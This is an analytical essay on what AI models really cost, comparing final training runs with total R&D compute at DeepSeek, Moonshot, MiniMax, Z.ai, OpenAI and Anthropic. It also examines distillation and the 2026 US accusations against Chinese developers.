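Moonshot used H800s and did the arithmetic in 16-bit format, because early tests suggested that 8-bit arithmetic might make the model worse. The H800's peak speed in that format is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The table gives the cost of pretraining in millions of dollars.

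| Utilisation | GPU-hours | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 million | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 37% | 2.3 million | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 25% | 3.4 million | 5.1 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 5.7 million | 8.5 | 11.4 | 17.0 |

Pretraining K2 would have cost $4.6 million at $2 per chip-hour if the chips ran at 37% of their peak speed, which is slightly optimistic but possible. DeepSeek's chips ran about 7% slower than that when it trained V3, and at that speed pretraining K2 would have cost $4.9 million.

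The $4.6 million is therefore a plausible cost for pretraining the K2 base model, but it would cover little or none of the training that turned that model into K2 Thinking. The match doesn't show that CNBC's source had seen Moonshot's accounts, because anyone could have worked out a similar figure from the technical report.

The money may instead have covered only the additional training for K2 Thinking. It would have bought 2.3 million GPU-hours, almost 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero. Developers were spending much more on reinforcement learning by late 2025, so this can't be ruled out. In that case, K2 and K2 Thinking together would have cost about $9.5 million.

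Neither reading includes the research that Yang mentioned. Before the full run, Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters to study a problem that made training unstable. It also trained a series of small models to decide how many experts K2 should have, and found that a model with more experts learns better even if each token still goes to only eight of them. K2 has 384 experts per layer against V3's 256, and Moonshot estimates that a model as sparse as K2 needs about 13% less compute than one as sparse as V3 to reach the same pretraining loss. Moonshot also had language models rewrite some of the training text and create more than 20,000 imaginary software tools for training K2 in tool use.

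K2 needed only 8% less compute than V3, whose cost DeepSeek had published almost a year earlier. Anyone who accepted the V3 figure had little reason to find $4.6 million remarkable. Someone who mistakenly counted all of K2's trillion parameters as active, however, would expect pretraining to cost about $155 million.

### The reaction compared with January 2025

The response to K2 Thinking is easier to measure among developers than among investors. The Star reports that it became the most popular model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Moonshot's announcement drew 4.5 million views on X. CNBC's cost figure added to the model's popularity and to talk of another "DeepSeek moment". Downloads and views don't show whether anyone sold shares because of the figure.

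Investors had less reason to react to either figure than they had in January. R1 had been public for eight months when DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure, so they already knew the model's abilities, its price and the much larger cost of V3. K2 Thinking was more like the January case, because the model and the cost claim appeared within days of each other. But by then cloud companies were increasing their capital spending, and investors could take this as evidence that cheap Chinese models had not reduced demand for chips.

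## What AI companies spend beyond the final training run

Yang said that research and experiments made up a major part of Kimi K2 Thinking's cost, but he didn't say how much they cost, and few developers do. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax (language and video models) and Z.ai (the GLM language models), had to disclose their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with the disclosed total.

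### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

The table also includes OpenAI, for which Epoch AI had made a similar estimate a year earlier. The last row is the share multiplied by the total.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
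| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The OpenAI column is the least certain, because both its total and its share are outside estimates. The Chinese filings show that MiniMax and Z.ai also spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the final runs of released models, even though they had a small fraction of OpenAI's budget and a different business.

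R&D compute was also the largest expense at both companies. Epoch AI took the following figures, in millions of dollars, from the two prospectuses.

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |

If the shares from the first table hold for these periods, final training runs accounted for about 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's.

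### Matching spending to models

A company pays for a model's experiments and training months before it releases the model. Denain and Wu therefore compared each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later.

The length of this lag matters because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If the true lag were two quarters, the spending behind the same models would be about $3.8 billion instead of $5 billion, and the share spent on final runs would be 12.6% instead of 9.6%.

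The totals for the Chinese companies may also be too low. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending at $141 million for twelve months, but Epoch AI's breakdown puts it at $142 million for just nine of those months. Together, the two sources imply that Z.ai spent only $33 million in the second half of 2024, then $183 million in the next six months. Z.ai's spending may have jumped more than fivefold, or the two sources' figures may cover different things. If each company had spent at its 2025 rate throughout, final runs would have taken about 17% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai.

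Z.ai's total also leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns. It does include fees paid to outside computing services, which Denain and Wu think the company mainly relied on. Making all these corrections to the Chinese totals would lower the share spent on final runs, which strengthens the finding that final runs account for a minority of spending.

### How uncertain the shares are

The R&D totals come from company accounts, but the cost of the final runs is estimated from the number of operations, utilisation and an hourly price. Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing values at random each time. Their plausible ranges were 15% to 35% for pretraining utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price, with a tenth of the draws falling below each range and a tenth above it. They also drew a model's training compute from a range if its developer had not published enough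 to calculate it.

In each draw they applied the same utilisation and price to all the models, assuming that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low values cancel out, making the result look more precise than it is. Price and utilisation alone make the cost of the final runs uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

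MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Denain and Wu consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more.

Without the Hailuo models, final training runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo used a third of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be about 18%.

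### Why shares of operations differ

These figures are shares of spending. The final run's share of computing operations is probably higher, because engineers try to keep every chip busy during that run. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, and the company pays for those hours even though the chips do little arithmetic.

If final runs take 22.6% of spending and use the chips at 30% of their peak speed, while everything else runs at 15%, then final runs account for 37% of the operations. The gap between the two shares would be smaller for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning, which also uses the chips poorly. V3's final run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and even if it accounted for exactly a tenth of DeepSeek's spending, multiplying that figure by ten would not give the company's total computation.

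### Do followers spend a larger share on final runs?

Denain and Wu reason that followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, because they can skip many of the experiments that leaders needed. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude on a large scale, which would be one way to save on research. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

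There is only weak evidence, even for MiniMax, that learning from rivals lets a developer spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final training runs. Most of the difference between MiniMax's share and OpenAI's disappears when the video model is excluded, and some of the rest could come from an R&D total that is too low. A final run also has to be fairly large to produce a competitive model, so a developer with a small budget may spend a larger share on it even if it has learned nothing from its rivals.

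The share is also a poor test of whether followers save money, because learning from a leader can make the final run cheaper as well as the experiments. A follower that needs half as many experiments and half as much final training halves its costs without changing the share. A better test would compare the total R&D compute that a leader and a follower needed to reach the same capability, but that requires knowing how each company divided its spending among its models.

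### What the shares imply for DeepSeek-V3

V3's final run cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. If that run used between 9.6% and 22.6% of the R&D compute behind the model, all of that compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. Interconnects' guess about V3's pretraining experiments implies a total of $17 million to $28 million.

This is only a rough indication of what V3 cost to develop. The shares are based on a company's R&D compute for a year and all the models it released, and a single model can differ a lot from the average. Some experiments for V3 also helped DeepSeek build R1 and later models, and V3 benefited from work on V2, where DeepSeek introduced compressed attention. There is no correct way to divide the cost of this shared work between models.

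DeepSeek may also differ from the other companies, so its actual spending could be below $25 million if it ran unusually few experiments, or above $58 million if it used idle chips freely. Even the upper figure leaves out staff. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150. At an average of $130,000 each, an amount chosen for illustration, they would cost almost $20 million a year, more than three times the cost of V3's final run.

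### SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's servers

Four days after Nvidia's fall, SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and put the cost of operating them at $944 million. People who doubted the $5.6 million figure often cited these estimates as DeepSeek's true costs.

SemiAnalysis based its $1.6 billion estimate on its belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. About 10,000 were H100s, 10,000 were H800s, and most of the rest were presumably H20s, a weaker version for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis got this count by tracking the chip supply, not from DeepSeek's accounts. The estimate works out to $32,000 for each chip and its share of the server, which is a plausible price, so the total is about as reliable as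 the chip count.

According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek still shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that spun it off in May 2023. The chips were spread over several sites, and the two companies used them for trading, serving users, research and training. High-Flyer used AI for trading and had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the US restricted their sale.

The $1.6 billion is the price of equipment that lasts for years, while the $5.6 million is the cost of using some of it for two months, so the nearly 300-fold gap between them does not show that DeepSeek understated its costs by that much. V3's final run used 2,048 of the 50,000 chips, about 4%, and the rest were available for other work at the same time.

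SemiAnalysis's estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3's training run. The $944 million operating cost must cover several years, because over a single year it would come to $2.16 per chip-hour, more than the full rental price DeepSeek assumed. If the server and operating costs both cover four years of constant use, they total about $1.45 per chip-hour, and V3's 2.8 million chip-hours would cost $4.0 million. If the chips were idle half the time, the run would cost $8.1 million. DeepSeek's figure falls between these two results.

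SemiAnalysis, like Interconnects and Bank of America, objected to treating the cost of the final run as the cost of the whole model. But it seems to have been wrong about why DeepSeek left the amount of compute out of the R1 paper. It argued that the amount would reveal more GPUs than DeepSeek's story of frugality suggested. When DeepSeek published the amount eight months later, the main training stages had each used 512 chips, a quarter as many as V3.

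The chip count suggests that DeepSeek could afford far more research than V3's final run implies. At $2 an hour, the $25 million to $58 million calculated above would pay for 1,400 to 3,300 chips running all year, or 3% to 7% of the 50,000. The other chips may have been used for trading, serving users or working on other models, or may have sat idle, and some may have arrived only recently. DeepSeek may also have done many more experiments than that range assumes. SemiAnalysis's figures don't break down chip hours by use, so they can't show which of these explanations is right.

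### What Anthropic's filings show

Patel and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic would not need to raise billions of dollars if Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cost of tens of millions were its only cost. Anthropic has since made its accounts public. On 26 October 2026, it filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results. The filings list compute and infrastructure as a single expense.

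| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

The half-year amounts come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the April to June amounts come from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The January to March amounts are the difference between the two. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports the compute figure for the latest quarter.

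Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% from one quarter to the next, but the amount of computing it bought probably rose by less, because part of the latest increase reflects higher prices. About $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed this short-term compute for most of its $567 million operating loss.

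The accounts support Epoch AI's earlier estimate of Anthropic's compute spending, at least in total. Epoch AI's figures for R&D compute and inference in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. The accounts show $2.3 billion for the first half of that year. If that doubled in the second half, in line with Epoch AI's growth rate of fourfold a year, the total would be $7.0 billion.

But a single expense line isn't enough to check whether Epoch AI divided the money correctly, and its 2025 proportions can't be applied to 2026. Epoch AI estimated that inference cost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving users would have cost about $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing. Inference must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but how much was left for research is unclear.

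Anthropic's R&D spending was probably still very large. If R&D took only a third of the compute budget, it came to $6.3 billion over the nine months. A tenth of that would pay for about four final runs of 10^26 FLOP at $160 million each. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so final runs may well have taken a tenth of its R&D compute or less, unless the largest Claude models cost far more.

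Anthropic has published one partial breakdown of its R&D compute, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for tracking AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%. If R&D again took a third of the quarter's compute budget, the AI-driven research cost about $30 million that week, more than five times the cost of V3's final run.

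OpenAI's accounts for 2025 leaked to the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the company had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Almost half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. These totals don't isolate training, but they show that the cost of a single final run is a poor guide to the cost of running a frontier company.

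### Which figure best indicates competitive position

The cost of a final run is the right figure for judging how efficiently a developer trained one model, but a poor one for comparing developers, because it leaves out most of the work of improving the next model. In the periods Denain and Wu studied, OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but 35 times as much on R&D compute. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 23 times as much on R&D compute.

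Spending on R&D compute over a year or more is probably the best single cost figure for judging a company's competitive position. It includes the experiments that produce new methods but excludes the cost of serving users, which mostly reflects how popular the company's products already are. It also doesn't require dividing the cost of shared research between models.

Its main weakness is that it measures effort rather than success. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less total computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet Anthropic's models stayed at the frontier. How much a company gets from each dollar depends on how good its methods are and how much it relies on expensive short-term contracts.

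The value of the chips a company owns can overstate or understate what it spends on AI. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion figure includes hardware that DeepSeek shared with a hedge fund. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because until recently it rented nearly all its capacity. Its signed contracts are a better guide to its future size. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments. These commitments are also a risk. Tully found that 70% of the value of Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts, $630 billion in the original filing, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay even if demand is lower than expected.

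Whether a company can keep up its R&D spending depends on what it earns. MiniMax's R&D compute cost 2.7 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's cost almost seven times its revenue in the first half of that year. Anthropic's total compute bill, including inference, was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Cheap final runs help the Chinese firms release good models, but they need outside investors or profitable parent companies to pay for research on a scale close to that of the American firms.

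## Distillation: training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. A published training cost for the student may include the price of the teacher's answers, but never what another company spent making the teacher. US companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of relying on distillation, and in September 2026 three US security agencies cited it to dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure.

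### How a student learns

The student's developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them and discards the poor answers. It then fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, much as a model learns to predict web pages in pretraining. The best examples include the teacher's reasoning, because it shows how to divide a problem into steps and recover from a mistake.

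Reinforcement learning is more expensive than distillation because the model has to find good reasoning by trial and error, while a distilled student is given finished solutions from the start. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers, many of them wrong, and used 101,000 GPU-hours. A teacher can also support reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts, so the student can do more than copy the teacher's answers.

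The teacher's owner recovers part of its research costs through the price of each answer and spreads those costs over all its customers, so a rival that buys a thousandth of the answers pays for roughly a thousandth of the research. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model answers a difficult question once, and a Chinese team can then keep the answer and train its own system on it (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

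### The $50 reasoning model

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a reasoning model by training it on 1,000 examples. Many news reports put the cost at under $50.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, began with 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote its reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers then dropped badly formatted examples and questions that Qwen could already answer. They kept 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned at length.

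Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. That comes to $14 at $2 per GPU-hour and about $48 at Amazon's October 2026 on-demand price, so "under $50" is a fair estimate of what this one run cost.

The researchers also used a technique they call budget forcing when the model answers questions. If the model tries to stop reasoning, their software can add the word "Wait", which makes it continue and often correct itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions).

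| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Qwen solved 8, s1 solved 17 and Gemini solved 18, so the test is too small to separate s1 from its teacher, Gemini.

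The $50 covers very little of what made s1 possible. Alibaba paid for Qwen's pretraining, and Google paid to develop Gemini. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, takes 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $4.6 million, more than 300,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning. The $50 also leaves out the cost of generating 59,029 answers with Gemini, grading and sorting questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and experimenting with other selections of examples.

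Those experiments help explain why so little training was enough. Training on all 59,029 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set were correct, so Qwen can't have gained mainly by learning right answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the work, concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained model. On that view, the 1,000 examples taught Qwen when and how to use an ability it had gained from pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for.

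The team soon produced a better version, s1.1, by replacing Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts.

### The small models distilled from R1

DeepSeek published a larger demonstration in January 2025, together with R1. It used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It did no reinforcement learning on these six models. DeepSeek's cost table for R1 includes $10,000 for creating fine-tuning examples, probably the same set.

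The results below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
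| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The two Qwen 32B rows show how much computing power distillation can save. DeepSeek gave one copy of the model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on R1's answers. The distilled copy scored 26 points higher on AIME and also did better at science and programming. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to improve by reinforcement learning alone and may still not match distilled ones.

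The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, easily beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored 16 points lower on GPQA and only half as high on LiveCodeBench. A likely reason is that a small model can hold a way of reasoning about mathematics more easily than broad knowledge of science and programming.

These student models got their pretraining from models that Alibaba and Meta had published, and their reasoning from a teacher model that DeepSeek owned. Nobody therefore disputes that DeepSeek was entitled to use both.

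### What transfers and what does not

*The Distillation Game* (2026) later measured how much a student gains on easier and harder tasks. Researchers fine-tuned the small open model Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning from versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
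|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, the student scored about 50 points higher when trained on the teachers' reasoning than when trained on final answers. On the harder problems, the difference was between one and five points. The starting scores are so low that the model may not have known how to present an answer, so part of the 50-point gain may come from learning the format. Even so, the same teachers helped far less when the problems were hard for a model of that size.

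*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) defines a measure of what the student fails to pick up:

transfer gap = teacher's gain from reinforcement learning − student's gain from distillation

As a rough example, DeepSeek's figures show that V3's base model scored 15.6% on AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, a gain of 64 points. The chat version of Qwen 32B scored 26.7% and the student distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, a gain of 46 points. The transfer gap is therefore about 18 points, although R1 scored only 7 points higher than its student. This measure is imperfect because a student may also learn things the teacher knew before its reinforcement learning.

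Distillation sometimes makes the student model worse. In the experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation improved the student in most cases, but on some tasks at least one distilled model did worse than before.

Some skills transfer without any training. In *D-Skill* (2026), a capable model compares how a teacher and a student handle the same tasks and writes instructions for the student to follow. This closed 75% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. The instructions help only with procedures such as planning and checking, and can't give the student deeper calculation, better perception or a larger underlying capacity.

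A developer can therefore buy ways of working quite cheaply. The student's own pretraining still limits how far it can use them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models despite access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models.

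DeepSeek's R1 paper says that the company trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denies that DeepSeek deliberately included such data in the last phase of pretraining. Developers usually distil in post-training, however, so DeepSeek's account of pretraining and OpenAI's accusation could both be true.

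Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by AI agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of tools, programming, data analysis, vision |
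| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, the company best known for cheap training, accounts for less than 1% of the total.

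Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that other companies saw some of the same activity, but outsiders can't inspect its records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies, and in the same post it used the findings to argue for export controls. The records can show who collected answers and how many, but not how many of those answers went into a released model or how much worse the model would have been without them.

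Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate and common method, which leading developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to competitors using Claude's answers in violation of its terms. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that American companies' efforts to prevent misuse have had mixed success, and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access for customers.

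### What 13 million answers would cost

Anthropic doesn't say how long the answers were or what MiniMax paid. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the total would be:

13 million × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $390,000

MiniMax spent an estimated $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, so the answers would have cost less than 0.3% of that. On the same assumptions, Moonshot's 3.4 million answers would have cost $102,000 and DeepSeek's 150,000 would have cost $4,500.

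The calculation leaves out the cost of sending the questions, and programming agents often write much longer answers. At 20,000 tokens each, the 13 million answers would cost $3.9 million, still under 3% of MiniMax's research budget.

Training on the answers is cheaper still. The 2,000-token answers total 26 billion tokens. One pass over them with a model that has V3's 37 billion active parameters would take about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP and cost about $9,000 at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

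Adding the price of a teacher's answers therefore changes a model's published cost very little. The published cost also leaves out the teacher's development cost, which is much larger, but there is no obvious way to assign the student a share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about 10,000 times the $390,000. But Anthropic would have spent that money anyway to serve its own customers, and MiniMax gained only some of Claude's abilities.

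### The claim that Kimi K3 learned from Claude

In July 2026, as Moonshot was releasing Kimi K3, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build the model. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that Kratsios made the accusation on X and said Moonshot had developed a special platform for large-scale distillation.

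The same week, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), putting Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List would effectively cut off US access without a licence.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers were unconvinced by the US claims, citing the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

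People sometimes treat a model's description of itself as evidence of distillation, for example when a Chinese model introduces itself as Claude. This is weak evidence because a model has no record of how its developer trained it. It produces a likely reply, and the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name. DeepSeek found OpenAI answers in ordinary web pages, so a model could pick up another model's habits even if its developer had never used that model. A correct name is equally weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can fine-tune any student model to give it.

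Less obvious traits might eventually provide better evidence. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for a particular animal passed to a student through mathematics solutions. The student's accuracy on other mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of a comparison model's, so a developer that looked only at test scores would not have noticed. But the researchers knew which teacher and preference to look for, and an investigator of K3 would have to rule out web text as the source.

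The strongest evidence about K3 would be Moonshot's training data and the records held by Anthropic and the US government. Without them, outsiders can judge the accusation plausible, given Anthropic's earlier findings about Moonshot, but can't judge how much Claude's outputs contributed to K3.

### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy. The table is based on the fuller account in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

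| Company | Alleged teachers include | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | training Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 respectively |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | customer service and agent tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 models | programming and agent tasks in Step 4 |
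| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning |

The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". Earlier critics had objected that the figure covers only V3's final training run, but the agencies' objection would apply even if DeepSeek had counted all of its own experiments.

However, many of the teachers they list for DeepSeek are too recent to have been used for the original V3, the model that cost $5.6 million. The list includes Claude 3.7, three later Claude models, previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several GPT-4 variants. Only the GPT-4 variants existed when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. DeepSeek could have used the newer models to train the updated versions it released afterwards.

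The data can't have cost much either. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of GPT-4's answers would have cost DeepSeek $150,000, adding less than 3% to the published figure for V3. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting of DeepSeek's costs.

The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies inferred this and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

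Among other measures, the agencies advised AI companies to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that companies would sometimes wrongly suspect ordinary customers, who would then get worse answers with no way of knowing.

### How China has replied

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered its requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The foreign ministry dismissed them as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

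The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused the US of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. It said China would take countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies over distillation.

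The ministry named no American companies, but s1.1 is a public example of US researchers training a model on reasoning from a Chinese one, DeepSeek's R1. The ministry defended the technique, which doesn't answer the whole accusation because the dispute is mostly about permission. DeepSeek publishes R1 for others to use and build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors.

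In private talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials had come closer to discussing permission. US Commerce Department officials warned them that collecting American models' outputs could sometimes amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

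### Is distillation the main reason Chinese models caught up?

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The government documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

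The people Reuters spoke to disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a measurement, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

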